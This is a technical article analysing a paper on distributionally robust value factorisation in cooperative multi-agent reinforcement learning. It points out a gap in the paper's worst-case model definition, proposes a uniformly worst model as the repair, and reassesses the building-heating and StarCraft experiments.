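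Qu and colleagues return to this example in Remark 2 of their appendix to show that their definition succeeds where per-agent worst cases fail. They give agent 1 scores of 0.2 and 0.1 for its two actions, and agent 2 scores of 0.7 and 0.4, which lead to (1,1). But agent 1's scores come from $P_2$ and agent 2's from $P_1$. Their alternative solution, which leads to (2,2), swaps the two models. These two assignments of models to agents are the last two rows of the table, and the rule in Theorem 1 permits neither.

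If the rule let each agent pick its own model from those that are worst at $\mathbf a^J$, it would permit all four rows and would need another condition to exclude the first two. Line 2 of the proof would also no longer follow, because IGM concerns individual values from one model. The mixed scores would not describe anything that can happen. In the paper's first solution, they add up to 0.9 at (1,1), but (1,1) is worth 0.7 under either model.

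### Why a rectangular set is not enough

The rule can fail even with a rectangular set and only one agent, so the failure does not require the coupling between rows of different joint actions seen in Example 1. Suppose action 1 always yields 0.5, while action 2 yields 0.2 in one model and 0.9 in the other. The set is rectangular because action 1 has only one possible row and the adversary can choose either row for action 2.

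Action 1 is robustly optimal because it guarantees 0.5, while action 2 guarantees 0.2. Action 1 yields 0.5 in both models, so both are worst-case models for it. If $\hat P$ happens to be the second model, the agent values action 2 at 0.9 and chooses it, which lowers the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.2. Adding a second agent with no choice to make turns this into a team problem in which every model is additive.

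An algorithm could easily end up with such a model. Against the total-variation adversary, the robots carrying the beam should go south together. To find a model that is worst for going south, an algorithm has to lower the south row but does not need to change the north row. The result can be the model in which only the south motor is faulty, and robots that take their scores from that model go north.

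In the abstract of the conference version, Qu and colleagues still state that DrIGM holds for their definition, with no condition on which worst model the agents use.

### A model that is worst for every joint action

The repair is to use a model $P^*$ that minimises the value of every joint action at every joint history. Then

$$Q_{\text{tot}}^{P^*}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)=Q_{\text{tot}}^{\mathcal P}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\quad\text{for every }\mathbf h\text{ and }\mathbf a.$$

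With $P^*$ in place of $\hat P$, both sides of line 3 are the best joint actions of the same function, so they are equal. The rest of the proof is unchanged. The designer also no longer has to find $\mathbf a^J$ first, because $P^*$ does not depend on it.

Such a model exists whenever the set is rectangular and the minima exist, which follows from the robust Bellman equation given earlier. In the one-agent example, it is the model in which action 2 gives a reward of 0.2. For the beam, it lowers both the north and south rows.

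The difference between $\hat P$ and $P^*$ has a counterpart in ordinary decision problems. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes between a policy that is optimal for a given starting distribution and one that is uniformly optimal, meaning optimal from every start. Only the first can act badly in states it never reaches. Grand-Clément compares the uniformly optimal policy to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which players would act well even in parts of the game they never visit.

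We can think of the adversary as choosing rows to minimise the team's value. Then $\hat P$ is an optimal plan for the adversary only if the team starts with $\mathbf a^J$. It may contain harmless rows for joint actions that the team was not expected to take, and agents rely on those rows when they use $\hat P$ to compare joint actions. $P^*$ is the adversary's uniformly optimal plan, so its rows minimise the team's value whichever joint actions the team takes.

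A uniformly worst model is sufficient but not necessary. In the one-agent example, any model in which action 2 yields less than 0.5 leads to the right choice. More generally, a model is sufficient if all its best joint actions are robustly optimal. But checking this requires the robust values of the joint actions, which an algorithm could use directly instead.

### What each agent can see

Using one model also avoids a problem unrelated to line 3. Under the original rule, $\hat P$ depends on the joint history $\mathbf h$, but agent $i$ knows only its local history $h_i$, and its score is supposed to depend only on $h_i$ and $a_i$.

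Suppose robot B can see a warning light, which is red or green, while robot A cannot see it and has to choose a gate. The north gate gives a reward of 0.5 in every model. The south gate gives 0.2 or 0.9, and the adversary can choose separately for each colour of the light. North is robustly optimal under either colour, and every model is a worst case for it because its reward is always the same. The designer could therefore use a model in which south gives 0.2 when the light is red, and a different one in which it gives 0.9 when the light is green. A would then need two scores for south at the same local history. With the uniformly worst model, south is worth 0.2 under either colour, so A needs only one score.

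However, a single model does not guarantee that suitable individual values exist across all joint histories. Theorem 1 applies to one joint history at a time, but A's scores must work at every joint history that looks the same to A. The worst case can rule out such scores even if they exist under the nominal model.

For example, suppose the payoffs change so that south always gives 7.5, while north gives 10 if the light is green, and 20 or 0 with equal probability if it is red. Under the nominal model, north averages 10 under either light, so A should go north and doesn't need to know the colour. If the adversary moves probability 0.25 from the best outcome to one that gives nothing, south's average falls to 5.625, and north's falls to 7.5 under green and 5 under red. A should then go north on green and south on red. It cannot do this without seeing the light, so no individual values satisfy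 DrIGM at both joint histories.

In this example, planning for the worst case creates a need for communication. The total-variation adversary lowers the value of the gamble more than that of the certain payoff, and only B can tell which of the two A would get. A contamination set of the same size would not create this need, because it reduces the average at the north gate to 7.5 under both lights.

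### When no single model is worst

If the uncertainty set couples its rows, $P^*$ may not exist. In Example 1, neither (1,1) nor (2,2) is the best joint action under either model, so agents using scores that satisfy IGM under one of the models never choose them. Averaging the two models does not help. With a weight of 1/4 on $P_1$ and 3/4 on $P_2$, all four joint actions are worth 0.7 and all the agents' scores are tied, so the agents might choose (1,2) or (2,1).

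A designer could instead enlarge the set until it is rectangular. For a single decision, this leaves the robust values unchanged, since the adversary already responds to each joint action separately. Over many decisions, it can lower them greatly. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a decision maker moves from a start state to either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0, then returns to the start. The first action leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$.

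Suppose $p$ is either 0 or 1, the decision maker does not know which, and $\gamma=0.8$. Someone who knew $p$ would always reach the good state, which is worth 2.22 in total. Someone who doesn't know it can choose at random the first time, see what happens, and play perfectly from then on. This guarantees an expected value of 1.82. But in the rectangular version of the set, the adversary can make both actions lead to the bad state at every visit, so the robust value is 0. The larger set has a uniformly worst model, but that model describes a world that the designer knows to be impossible. (Grand-Clément treats $p$ as known in this example, and the figures for an unknown $p$ are calculations from his formula.)

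Another approach is to look for a good policy without deriving it from any single model. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study a finite list of partially observable problems that share their states, actions and observations. Such a list might arise when several experts disagree about how a system works. They give exact and approximate algorithms for finding a single policy with the highest worst-case reward across the list.

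In Example 1, this objective directly selects (1,1) or (2,2), even though neither is best in any one model. It doesn't give a rule for splitting the choice among agents, because Bovy and colleagues study problems with only one decision maker. A team would still have to compute the policy centrally and then give each agent its part.

### Splitting the worst-case values among the agents

With a rectangular set, the repaired rule needs individual values that satisfy IGM under $P^*$. Finding them requires factorising the robust joint values, which can have a different structure from the nominal ones.

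The rectangular version of Example 1 shows how this can fail. The values under its uniformly worst model equal the robust values, which are 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. These are neither additive nor monotone, so VDN and QMIX cannot represent them.

Because (1,1) and (2,2) are worth the same, the QTRAN constraints allow only tied individual values, as they did for two equally good gates. The agents can then choose (1,2), which guarantees only 0.4.

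The obstacle for QTRAN is the tie between (1,1) and (2,2), not the need for the agents to match actions. If (2,2) had a value of 0.68, each agent could prefer action 1 by 0.01 and every constraint would be satisfied. A change this small would make no difference for VDN or QMIX.

If a method cannot represent the correct robust values, fitting them approximately can still lead the agents to the wrong joint action. A least-squares fit of an additive table to the four robust values, weighted equally, gives 0.6 for (1,1), 0.5 for (1,2), 0.7 for (2,1) and 0.6 for (2,2). The agents then choose (2,1), which appears to guarantee 0.7 but guarantees only 0.6. The closest monotone table gives (1,1), (2,1) and (2,2) the same value of 0.67 and leaves (1,2) at 0.4. For that table to be monotone in the agents' scores, agent 1 must prefer action 2 and agent 2 must prefer action 1, so they again choose (2,1),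 the joint action that per-agent worst cases recommended. These fits are calculations, not published results.

#### Contamination and total variation

Whether robust values are harder to factorise than nominal ones depends on the uncertainty set. Suppose two robots try to complete a delivery worth 1, and a failed delivery is worth 0. Each robot that goes north adds 0.4 to the probability of success, so the nominal values are additive. With $\rho=0.3$ and no discounting, the two sets give:

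| Joint action | Nominal value | Contamination set | Total-variation ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| north-north | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| north-south | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| south-north | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| south-south | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Contamination multiplies every value by 0.7, so each robot now adds 0.28 whatever the other does. In general, the contamination backup multiplies the nominal average by one constant and adds another, which Wang calls affine. A table of averages that is additive or monotone therefore stays that way.

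The total-variation adversary subtracts 0.3 from the probability of success but cannot make it negative. Sending the first robot north therefore adds only 0.1, while sending the second adds another 0.4. The two diagonal values now add up to 0.5 and the other two to 0.2, so the table is no longer additive.

It is still monotone, because each robot does better by going north whatever the other does. This is always the case if the team can only succeed or fail and the nominal table is monotone, since a higher nominal probability of success never gives a lower robust one. With a third outcome, total variation can destroy monotonicity too. In the following example, matching gates lead to a modest payoff for certain, while different gates lead to a gamble:

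| Joint action | Outcome under the nominal model | Nominal value | Contamination set, $\rho=0.3$ | Total-variation ball, $\rho=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north-north | 0.6 for certain | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| north-south | 1 with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| south-north | 1 with probability 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| south-south | 0.6 for certain | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The nominal values are additive, and going south-north is best. Under the total-variation ball, each robot should choose the same gate as the other. The robust values have the same pattern as in Example 1, although the uncertainty set is a standard rectangular ball around an additive model. With contamination, the values remain additive and south-north remains best.

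In problems with many steps, contamination acts like a smaller discount factor, $\gamma(1-\rho)$. Its advantage therefore requires the nominal problem to be additive with that factor, not with the original $\gamma$.

When additivity has a natural cause, such as robots having separate errands and separate rewards, it holds for any discount factor in most cases. When it depends on a coincidence, it might fail if the discount factor changes. Suppose matching gates earn the team a bonus of 4 immediately, and different gates earn it a bonus of 5 one step later. Additivity requires the values for matching gates to have the same sum as the values for different gates. Without other rewards, a discount factor of 0.8 makes the sums equal, since $2\times4=8$ and $2\times0.8\times5=8$. With $\rho=0.25$, the factor falls to 0.6 and the second sum becomes 6, so additivity fails.

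### The conditions in Theorem 2

Theorem 2 connects DrIGM to the three familiar factorisation methods. The scores from Theorem 1 satisfy DrIGM if the joint values under every model in the uncertainty set are additive, are monotone in the individual values, or satisfy the QTRAN constraints.

In the first of the proof's two parts, Qu and colleagues show that each condition implies IGM under each model. For additive values, maximising every term maximises the sum. For monotone values, they replace the agents' actions with greedy ones, one agent at a time, and the joint value never falls. For QTRAN, they need only the equality at the greedy joint action, not the inequality at the other joint actions. When we substitute the definition of $V_{\text{tot}}$ into this equality, the individual values cancel, leaving the statement that the greedy joint action has the highest joint value.

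The second part applies Theorem 1, so the gap at line 3 also affects Theorem 2. Both models in Example 1 are additive, so they meet the first condition, but reading the scores from either one gives the wrong joint action.

The conditions are also hard to satisfy, since most total-variation balls contain models that are not additive. Remark 1 of the paper relaxes the assumption by requiring IGM only under the worst model. This helps if the worst model is $P^*$, because an additive, monotone or QTRAN factorisation of the robust joint values is then sufficient for DrIGM, even if the other models can't be factorised.

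Qu and colleagues illustrate the relaxed condition with Example 2, which they present as showing that DrIGM can address cases where IGM fails. Training and testing both use the environment $P_1$, where the four joint actions have values 0.7, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5. Under $P_2$, every joint action leads to the same state and is worth 0.4. $P_2$ is worst for every joint action, and its values are additive, unlike those under $P_1$.

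The example is correct about additivity but shows little else. All four robust values are 0.4, so any choice satisfies DrIGM, and the agents' scores under $P_2$ are all tied. The agents could therefore choose (1,2) and get 0.4 in the test environment, where 1.0 was available. IGM also holds under $P_1$. Agent 1 does better with action 2 and agent 2 does better with action 1, whatever the other does, so the values are monotone and QMIX can represent them. Even a least-squares additive fit with equal weights selects (2,1), the best joint action.

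A different example makes the point better. Suppose the nominal success probabilities are 0.8, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1, which are not additive. A total-variation adversary with $\rho=0.3$ reduces them to 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which are additive. The worst case is easier to factorise than the nominal one, and it still has a unique best joint action.

### What Theorem 3 guarantees

Theorem 3 is the source of the paper's claim to a robustness guarantee for the whole system. If the test environment $P_{\text{test}}$ belongs to the uncertainty set, then

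$$Q_{\text{tot}}^{P_{\text{test}}}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\ \ge\ Q_{\text{tot}}^{\mathcal P}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\quad\text{for every }\mathbf h\text{ and }\mathbf a.$$

The proof takes one line, because the lowest value in a set cannot exceed the value of any member. The left-hand side is the value of taking $\mathbf a$ and then playing as well as possible in the test environment, which the team could do only if it knew which environment it was in. The theorem therefore bounds what an informed team could achieve but gives no bound for the deployed team.

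Grand-Clément's example with an unknown $p$ shows how far apart the two can be. Each action, under its own worst model, leads to the bad state the first time. The formula then assumes perfect play from the next visit on, so both actions have a robust value of 1.42. On the next visit, the minimum again ranges over both models, and the actions are still tied at 1.42. A team that always breaks the tie by choosing the first action earns nothing if $p=0$. The inequality in Theorem 3 still holds, but we learn nothing useful about this team from it.

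For rectangular sets, a standard argument does provide a guarantee for the deployed policy. Let $\hat v(s)=\max_{\mathbf a}Q_{\text{tot}}^{\mathcal P}(s,\mathbf a)$ be the robust value of state $s$, and let $\hat\pi$ be a policy that takes a robustly optimal joint action in every state. Define an operator that evaluates $\hat\pi$ for one step in the test environment:

$$(Tv)(s)=r(s,\hat\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_{\text{test}}(s'\mid s,\hat\pi(s))\,v(s').$$

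The test environment's row is one of those that the adversary could have chosen, so the average of $\hat v$ under it is at least the adversary's minimum. By the robust Bellman equation, it follows that

$$(T\hat v)(s)\ \ge\ r(s,\hat\pi(s))+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,\hat\pi(s)}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\hat v(s')\ =\ \hat v(s).$$

Grand-Clément proves two facts about operators of this kind. They are monotone, so raising the input never lowers the output, and they are contractions whose unique fixed point is the policy's true value. Because of the first fact, applying $T$ again and again to $\hat v$ never lowers it. Because of the second, the results converge to the true value of $\hat\pi$ in the test environment. Therefore

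$$V^{\hat\pi,P_{\text{test}}}(s)\ \ge\ \hat v(s)\quad\text{for every state }s\text{ and every }P_{\text{test}}\in\mathcal P.$$

Designers want this guarantee because it applies to a policy that has no information about the test environment. It requires the agents to choose a robustly optimal joint action in every state they may reach, which DrIGM is meant to ensure. Correct robust joint values are not enough if the agents' separate scores lead them to choose a joint action that is not robustly optimal.

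Small errors do not make the guarantee worthless. If the joint action that the agents choose in each state has a robust value at most $\delta$ below the best, then $T\hat v$ is at least $\hat v-\delta$. Repeating the argument gives

$$V^{\hat\pi,P_{\text{test}}}(s)\ \ge\ \hat v(s)-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

An error of 0.1 in each state lowers the guarantee by up to 0.5 if $\gamma=0.8$, and by up to 10 if $\gamma=0.99$. The bound is therefore most useful for short problems, or if the agents' scores select the right joint action almost everywhere.

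## Algorithms built on the joint worst case and how they performed

The guarantee for a deployed team requires its agents to pick a nearly best robust joint action in every state they may reach. For problems with too many states to compute the robust joint values exactly, Qu and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate them. They combined each of two uncertainty sets, contamination and total variation, with VDN, QMIX and QTRAN. They tested all six combinations on building control and two of them on a video game.

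### One training step of robust VDN

Each agent has a neural network that turns its local history into a score for each of its actions. A second copy, called the target network, estimates future value. The algorithm keeps this copy's parameters fixed for thousands of steps before replacing them with the current ones, because estimates that changed with every update could make training unstable.

At each step the agents act in the training environment, mostly greedily but sometimes at random to explore. The algorithm stores the joint history, joint action, reward and next joint history, then draws a batch of 64 stored transitions. For each transition, it uses the target networks to find every agent's greedy action $\bar a_i'$ at its next local history $h_i'$. With the contamination set, it then computes the target

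$$y=r+\gamma(1-\rho)\sum_iQ_i(h_i',\bar a_i';\theta^-),$$

where $\theta^-$ stands for the target networks' parameters. Finally, it adjusts the current networks to reduce the squared difference between $y$ and the sum of their scores for the actions that the agents took.

Suppose robots A and B earn a team reward of 2, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho=0.2$. At the next history, the target networks give A's two gates scores of 3 and 1, and B's gates scores of 2 and 4. The highest scores for each robot, 3 and 4, add up to 7, so the target is $2+0.9\times0.8\times7=7.04$. If the current scores for the actions taken are 4 and 2, their sum is 1.04 below the target, and the update raises both. Ordinary VDN would also raise both scores, but its target would be 8.3. The robots have no separate rewards or adversaries.

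### Contamination as a shorter horizon

The factor $1-\rho$ comes from the contamination backup, which adds $\rho$ times the lowest state value to $1-\rho$ times the nominal average. Qu and colleagues assume that the lowest value is zero, so only $1-\rho$ times the nominal average remains, and each stored transition provides a sample of that average.

Robust VDN with contamination level $\rho$ is therefore ordinary VDN with the discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ gives an effective horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$, contamination lowers the discount factor to 0.891 and shortens the horizon from 100 steps to about 9. The horizon cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. In the building experiments, where a day has 288 steps and $\gamma$ is about 0.997, a contamination level of 0.0035 would halve the horizon.

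Researchers disagree about how useful this kind of robustness is. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) treats the equivalence as a sign that contamination sets have limited applicability. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the sets for systems subject to random perturbations, attacks or outliers in the data. Both views seem reasonable. If a sudden breakdown is equally likely whatever the team does, the team should give more weight to early rewards. But if some joint actions are riskier than others, the agents cannot identify the riskier ones from a smaller discount factor.

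Designers should use the smaller discount factor only in training. Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* that designers should keep the original factor when they test a policy in a changed environment. Later rewards still count, even if the agents planned as though those rewards might never come.

### The dual variable in the total-variation target

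Total variation needs a different target, because the adversary takes probability from the best outcomes. Assume again that the worst state is worth 0. Let $V(\mathbf h')$ be the highest robust joint value at the next joint history, and let $\eta$ be the value down to which the adversary removes probability. Outcomes above $\eta$ lose all their probability and outcomes below it keep theirs, which leaves a total of $1-\rho$ outside the worst state. If all of that were worth $\eta$, it would contribute $(1-\rho)\eta$. Outcomes below $\eta$ fall short of this, and subtracting the average shortfall gives the worst-case average:

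$$\max_{\eta\ge0}\Big\{(1-\rho)\,\eta-\mathbb E_{P^0}\big[\big(\eta-V(\mathbf h')\big)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $(x)_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. We call $\eta$ the dual variable, and we search for its best value instead of searching over models. For the beam at the north gate, which yields 20 or 0 with equal probability, $\rho=0.25$ and $\eta=20$ give $15-10=5$, the worst-case average found earlier. Setting $\eta$ to 10 or 30 gives only 2.5. At the south gate the best choice is $\eta=7.5$, so the dual variable must depend on the state and the joint action.

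The formula comes from Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*. It contains only an average under the nominal model, so an algorithm can estimate it from recorded transitions. Qu and colleagues train an extra network to produce $\eta(s,\mathbf a)$. Each training step uses one batch to improve this network and a second batch to improve the agents' scores, with the target

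$$y=r+\gamma(1-\rho)\,\eta(s,\mathbf a)-\gamma\Big(\eta(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_iQ_i(h_i',\bar a_i';\theta^-)\Big)_+.$$

*Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (2024) also fits a dual function by minimising a loss over recorded data. For a given $\eta$, a single next state gives an unbiased estimate of the expression in braces, which avoids the bias of applying the adversary directly to one sample. The correct $\eta$ gives the maximum, so a badly trained one makes the target lower on average, and therefore more cautious. The agents don't need the dual network after training.

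### The fail state when rewards are negative

Both targets require the lowest state value to be zero. Otherwise an algorithm would have to search for the worst state, which is difficult when there are too many states to list. Panaganti and colleagues therefore assume a fail state that gives no reward and that the team can never leave. They consider this assumption natural, since a robot that has fallen over and cannot get up is in such a state.

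Qu and colleagues also allow a weaker condition from *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It requires only that the lowest robust value be zero, but Gai and Shi still call it restrictive.

A fail state gives zero reward forever, so it is the worst state only if no other state has a negative value. In the building environment, the reward is minus a weighted sum of energy use and discomfort, so it is never positive. A fail state would therefore be the best state there, and the weaker condition fails as well.

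A small calculation shows what this does to the targets. Suppose the next state is worth −2 or −10 with equal probability, the worst state is worth −10, and $\rho=0.25$:

| | Correct worst-case average | Average in the simplified target |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | −7 | −4.5 |
| Total variation, $\eta$ may be negative | −8 | −5.5 |
| Total variation, $\eta\ge0$ | −8 | −6 |

The values in the first two rows are each 2.5 too high because the simplified targets omit $\rho$ times the lowest value. This term is the same for every joint action, so omitting it doesn't change their ranking, but the learned values are no longer a valid lower bound on performance. The problem in the last row is more serious because its value, −6, equals the ordinary average. A dual variable restricted to non-negative numbers therefore provides no robustness when every value is negative.

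Qu and colleagues state that restriction in their formula, but their dual network ends in a linear layer, which can produce negative numbers. Their total-variation agents were therefore probably trained to rank joint actions robustly. The rescaling of returns they describe applies to the reported results. Adding a large enough constant to every reward during training to make all rewards non-negative would have removed the doubt without changing which policy is best.

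### What changes for QMIX and QTRAN

Robust QMIX replaces the sum of the agents' scores with QMIX's mixing network, whose non-negative weights depend on the state. To compute the target, it uses the target copy of the mixing network to combine the agents' greedy scores at the next history. The rest of the step is the same as for VDN.

Robust QTRAN uses a separate network to estimate the joint value, and this network provides the future value in the target. The agents' scores still determine the next joint action, and two penalties tie these scores to the joint value. Let $D(\mathbf a)$ be the left-hand side of the QTRAN constraints, which should be zero at the agents' greedy joint action $\bar{\mathbf a}$ and non-negative elsewhere. The algorithm adds $D(\bar{\mathbf a})^2$ and $\min(D(\mathbf a),0)^2$ to the squared error, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

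The six algorithms fit the robust joint value directly and never compute a worst model. Training does not use the definition in Theorem 1, which takes the agents' scores from a model that is worst for one joint action. If the fit were exact, the joint values would be those of the uniformly worst model $P^*$, so the algorithms target the repaired definition even though the paper states the original one.

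The architectures of VDN and QMIX guarantee that the agents' greedy actions maximise the learned joint value, even if that value is wrong. When the robust values are not additive, robust VDN still represents them as a sum, and the resulting approximation error can change the agents' choice, as it did in the rectangular version of Example 1. Agreement between the agents' greedy actions and the learned joint value is therefore not evidence that the team has found a robustly optimal joint action.

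### The group-robust baseline

Qu and colleagues compare their algorithms with ordinary training and with a method from a different application. That method comes from *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (Liu, Iloglu and colleagues, 2025), which studies Amazon warehouses where robots drop packages into chutes. Each destination is an agent that asks for up to ten new chutes at a time. Packages without a free chute circulate again. The joint value is the sum of the agents' values, as in VDN, but a central program picks the joint action because the requests can't exceed the number of available chutes.

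The uncertainty concerns which packages arrive. Liu and colleagues divide four years of arrival patterns into 21 groups by week and allow the adversary any mixture of them. Since the expected reward of a mixture is the average of its groups' expected rewards, a single group always attains the worst case. The target is

$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb E_g\big[r(s,\mathbf a)\big]+\gamma\max_{\mathbf a'}Q_{\text{tot}}(s',\mathbf a').$$

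The adversary minimises only the immediate reward, although arrivals also affect the next state. If one group lowers the reward by 10 now and 0 later, and another lowers it by 8 now and 20 later, the method treats the first as worse.

Simulating every group for every decision is slow, so Liu and colleagues first train a predictor, called a contextual bandit, that estimates each group's reward for a given state and joint action. In a small simulated warehouse with nine groups, ordinary training left 2.16 percent of packages recirculating. Choosing groups at random during training reduced this to 1.56 percent, and choosing the predicted worst group reduced it to 0.56 percent. An exhaustive search for the worst group reached 0.55 percent but took almost ten times as long to train. In a larger simulation with 120 destinations, the method reduced recirculation by an average of 80 percent relative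 to a policy trained on one year's data.

The test with random groups separates the benefit of varied training data from the benefit of preparing for the worst case. Both helped in the warehouse. The building experiments have no such control.

### Heating buildings in other climates

The building experiments use SustainGym, a collection of simulated energy problems. Each agent controls the heat supplied to one zone of a building. It observes that zone's temperature, the outdoor and ground temperatures, sunlight and the heat from occupants. Each episode covers one day in five-minute steps.

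Qu and colleagues trained their algorithms and the ordinary ones on days 1 to 200 in hot, dry Tucson. They tested all the algorithms in three ways: in Tucson and five other climates on the same days, in Tucson on days 400 to 600, and in New York on days 400 to 600. Each result averages five training runs, and each test uses 50 episodes. They report each return $R$ as $(R+9000)/9000$, so 1 means no cost.

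Qu and colleagues report that, in the test across climates, the robust algorithms consistently outperformed both alternatives and that performance fell as the climate became less like Tucson's. They chose $\rho$ by validating in Tampa and Honolulu, so two of the five new climates were not entirely new to the robust algorithms.

The test on later days in Tucson gave these results, with standard errors:

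| Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.877 ± 0.012 | 0.895 ± 0.008 | 0.816 ± 0.036 |
| Group-robust | 0.624 ± 0.040 | 0.499 ± 0.022 | 0.508 ± 0.048 |
| Total variation | 0.898 ± 0.008 | 0.916 ± 0.006 | 0.861 ± 0.006 |
| Contamination | 0.869 ± 0.013 | 0.911 ± 0.005 | 0.825 ± 0.028 |

Total variation does best in every column, but it beats ordinary training by only 0.021 for VDN and QMIX and 0.045 for QTRAN. The paper calls this a seasonal shift, which may overstate the change. If the days are consecutive, days 400 to 600 are days 35 to 235 of the following year, and the training period covered about five sixths of those calendar days.

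The test in New York combines the later days with a new climate:

| Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.440 ± 0.040 | 0.478 ± 0.052 | 0.654 ± 0.066 |
| Group-robust | 0.624 ± 0.056 | 0.383 ± 0.053 | 0.520 ± 0.049 |
| Total variation | 0.627 ± 0.049 | 0.520 ± 0.048 | 0.733 ± 0.026 |
| Contamination | 0.551 ± 0.039 | 0.500 ± 0.075 | 0.682 ± 0.026 |

Qu and colleagues say that their algorithms achieve 10 to 40 percent higher average reward than ordinary training in this test. The table gives a wider range:

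| Improvement over ordinary training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, rise in rescaled return | 42.5% | 8.8% | 12.1% |
| Contamination, rise in rescaled return | 25.2% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Total variation, fall in original cost | 33.4% | 8.0% | 22.8% |
| Contamination, fall in original cost | 19.8% | 4.2% | 8.1% |

Only three of the six gains in rescaled return reach 10 percent. The percentages also depend on the constant 9000. The last two rows avoid this by showing the reduction in energy use and discomfort directly.

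With five runs per result, most of the gains are hard to distinguish from chance. If the runs are independent, VDN's gain is about three standard errors from total variation and about two from contamination. QTRAN's gain from total variation is about one standard error, and the other three gains are smaller. Total-variation training beats ordinary training in all six comparisons across the two tables, but this is weaker evidence than six separate experiments, because both tests use the same training conditions and may share the same trained agents.

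In New York, the choice of factorisation mattered at least as much as robust training. Ordinary QTRAN, at 0.654, did better than robust VDN and robust QMIX. But in Tucson, ordinary QTRAN did worst of the three.

In New York, the group-robust method scores 0.624, close to the 0.627 of total variation with VDN, but it does much worse elsewhere. It trained on five climates, which gave it more variety than its competitors, though none of the methods trained on New York. Its low score in Tucson may partly reflect how Qu and colleagues adapted it. In the original method, the predicted worst group generates both the reward and the next state. In their version, the predictor supplies the worst-case reward, while the episodes come from randomly chosen climates. They also extended the method to QMIX and QTRAN, which its designers had not developed it for.

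#### How far the theory applies to the buildings

The theoretical guarantee requires New York's model to lie in an uncertainty set around Tucson's, and it probably doesn't. Temperatures are continuous and the simulator follows physical equations, so the same state and joint action could lead to completely different next states in the two cities. The two next-state distributions would then have a total-variation distance of 1, and no ball with $\rho<1$ would contain New York's model. The reward function can also differ between locations, but the uncertainty sets cover only transitions. The results are therefore evidence that robust training can help where its guarantee doesn't apply.

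The published training settings also make it unclear how far ahead the agents learned to look. Training lasted 600 days, or 172,800 steps, and the algorithm updated the target networks every 25,000 steps, which allows six updates. Before the first update, the scores reflect one actual reward plus the discounted output of an untrained network. Each update adds one more reward, so by the end the scores reflect at most seven, which cover 35 minutes, although Qu and colleagues chose $\gamma$ for a horizon of a full day. With seven rewards and $\rho=0.1$, contamination would reduce the total weight on actual rewards only from about 6.9 to 5.2, far less than the change in discount factor suggests.

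Qu and colleagues report that robust training sometimes improved performance even in the training environment. They attribute this to fewer errors from partial observation and decentralised action. For contamination, the improvement may have a simpler cause. The target multiplies any error in the estimated future value by $\gamma(1-\rho)$ instead of $\gamma$, so errors fade faster as they pass from one estimate to the next. The algorithm is identical to an ordinary one with discount factor $\gamma(1-\rho)$, which would have the same advantage.

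### Noisy positions in StarCraft

The second benchmark is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Qu and colleagues used a hard map called 3s_vs_5z, in which three units fight five. They tested VDN and QMIX with contamination, and left out QTRAN because earlier work had found it performs poorly on this benchmark. In the test environment, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 to each agent's observation of every enemy's normalised position.

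For small values of $\rho$, the robust agents won significantly more often than ordinary ones. As $\rho$ increased, the gain first rose and then fell, and large values made the agents perform worse. Qu and colleagues explain that a small $\rho$ prepares the agents for the shift, but a large one makes them too conservative. The same pattern would appear if a somewhat shorter horizon helped on this map and a very short one did not. Under contamination, raising $\rho$ is equivalent to shortening the horizon, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

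The noise changes what the agents observe but not the rules of the battle. Formally, the uncertainty set could still include some noise, because Qu and colleagues define its rows over joint histories, which contain observations. However, they assume that the agents' observations together reveal the state exactly, and random errors in the enemies' positions violate that assumption. The test shows that the trained agents tolerate poor observations better, but it does not test them under different rules.

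### The missing comparison

No experiment includes agents that use per-agent worst cases. Even the group-robust baseline takes the worst case of the team's reward for each joint action. The experiments therefore compare robust training with ordinary training, and one joint worst case with another, but they don't compare the per-agent and joint definitions of robustness that motivate the paper.

Later work has not filled this gap, and no one appears to have independently replicated the building or StarCraft results. Farhat and colleagues and Gai and Shi study robust Markov games, and *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) continues this work. These methods are only loosely comparable because they are designed to find equilibria, not the team's best joint action.

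A direct test would be easy to build from robust VDN with total variation. Each agent would get its own dual variable $\eta_i$, and the target would become

$$y=r+\gamma\sum_i\Big[(1-\rho)\,\eta_i-\big(\eta_i-Q_i(h_i',\bar a_i';\theta^-)\big)_+\Big].$$

The designer would also have to fix the level of each agent's scores, for instance by requiring every score to be non-negative, and zero in the fail state. Otherwise the separate worst cases would depend on how training happened to divide the team's value.

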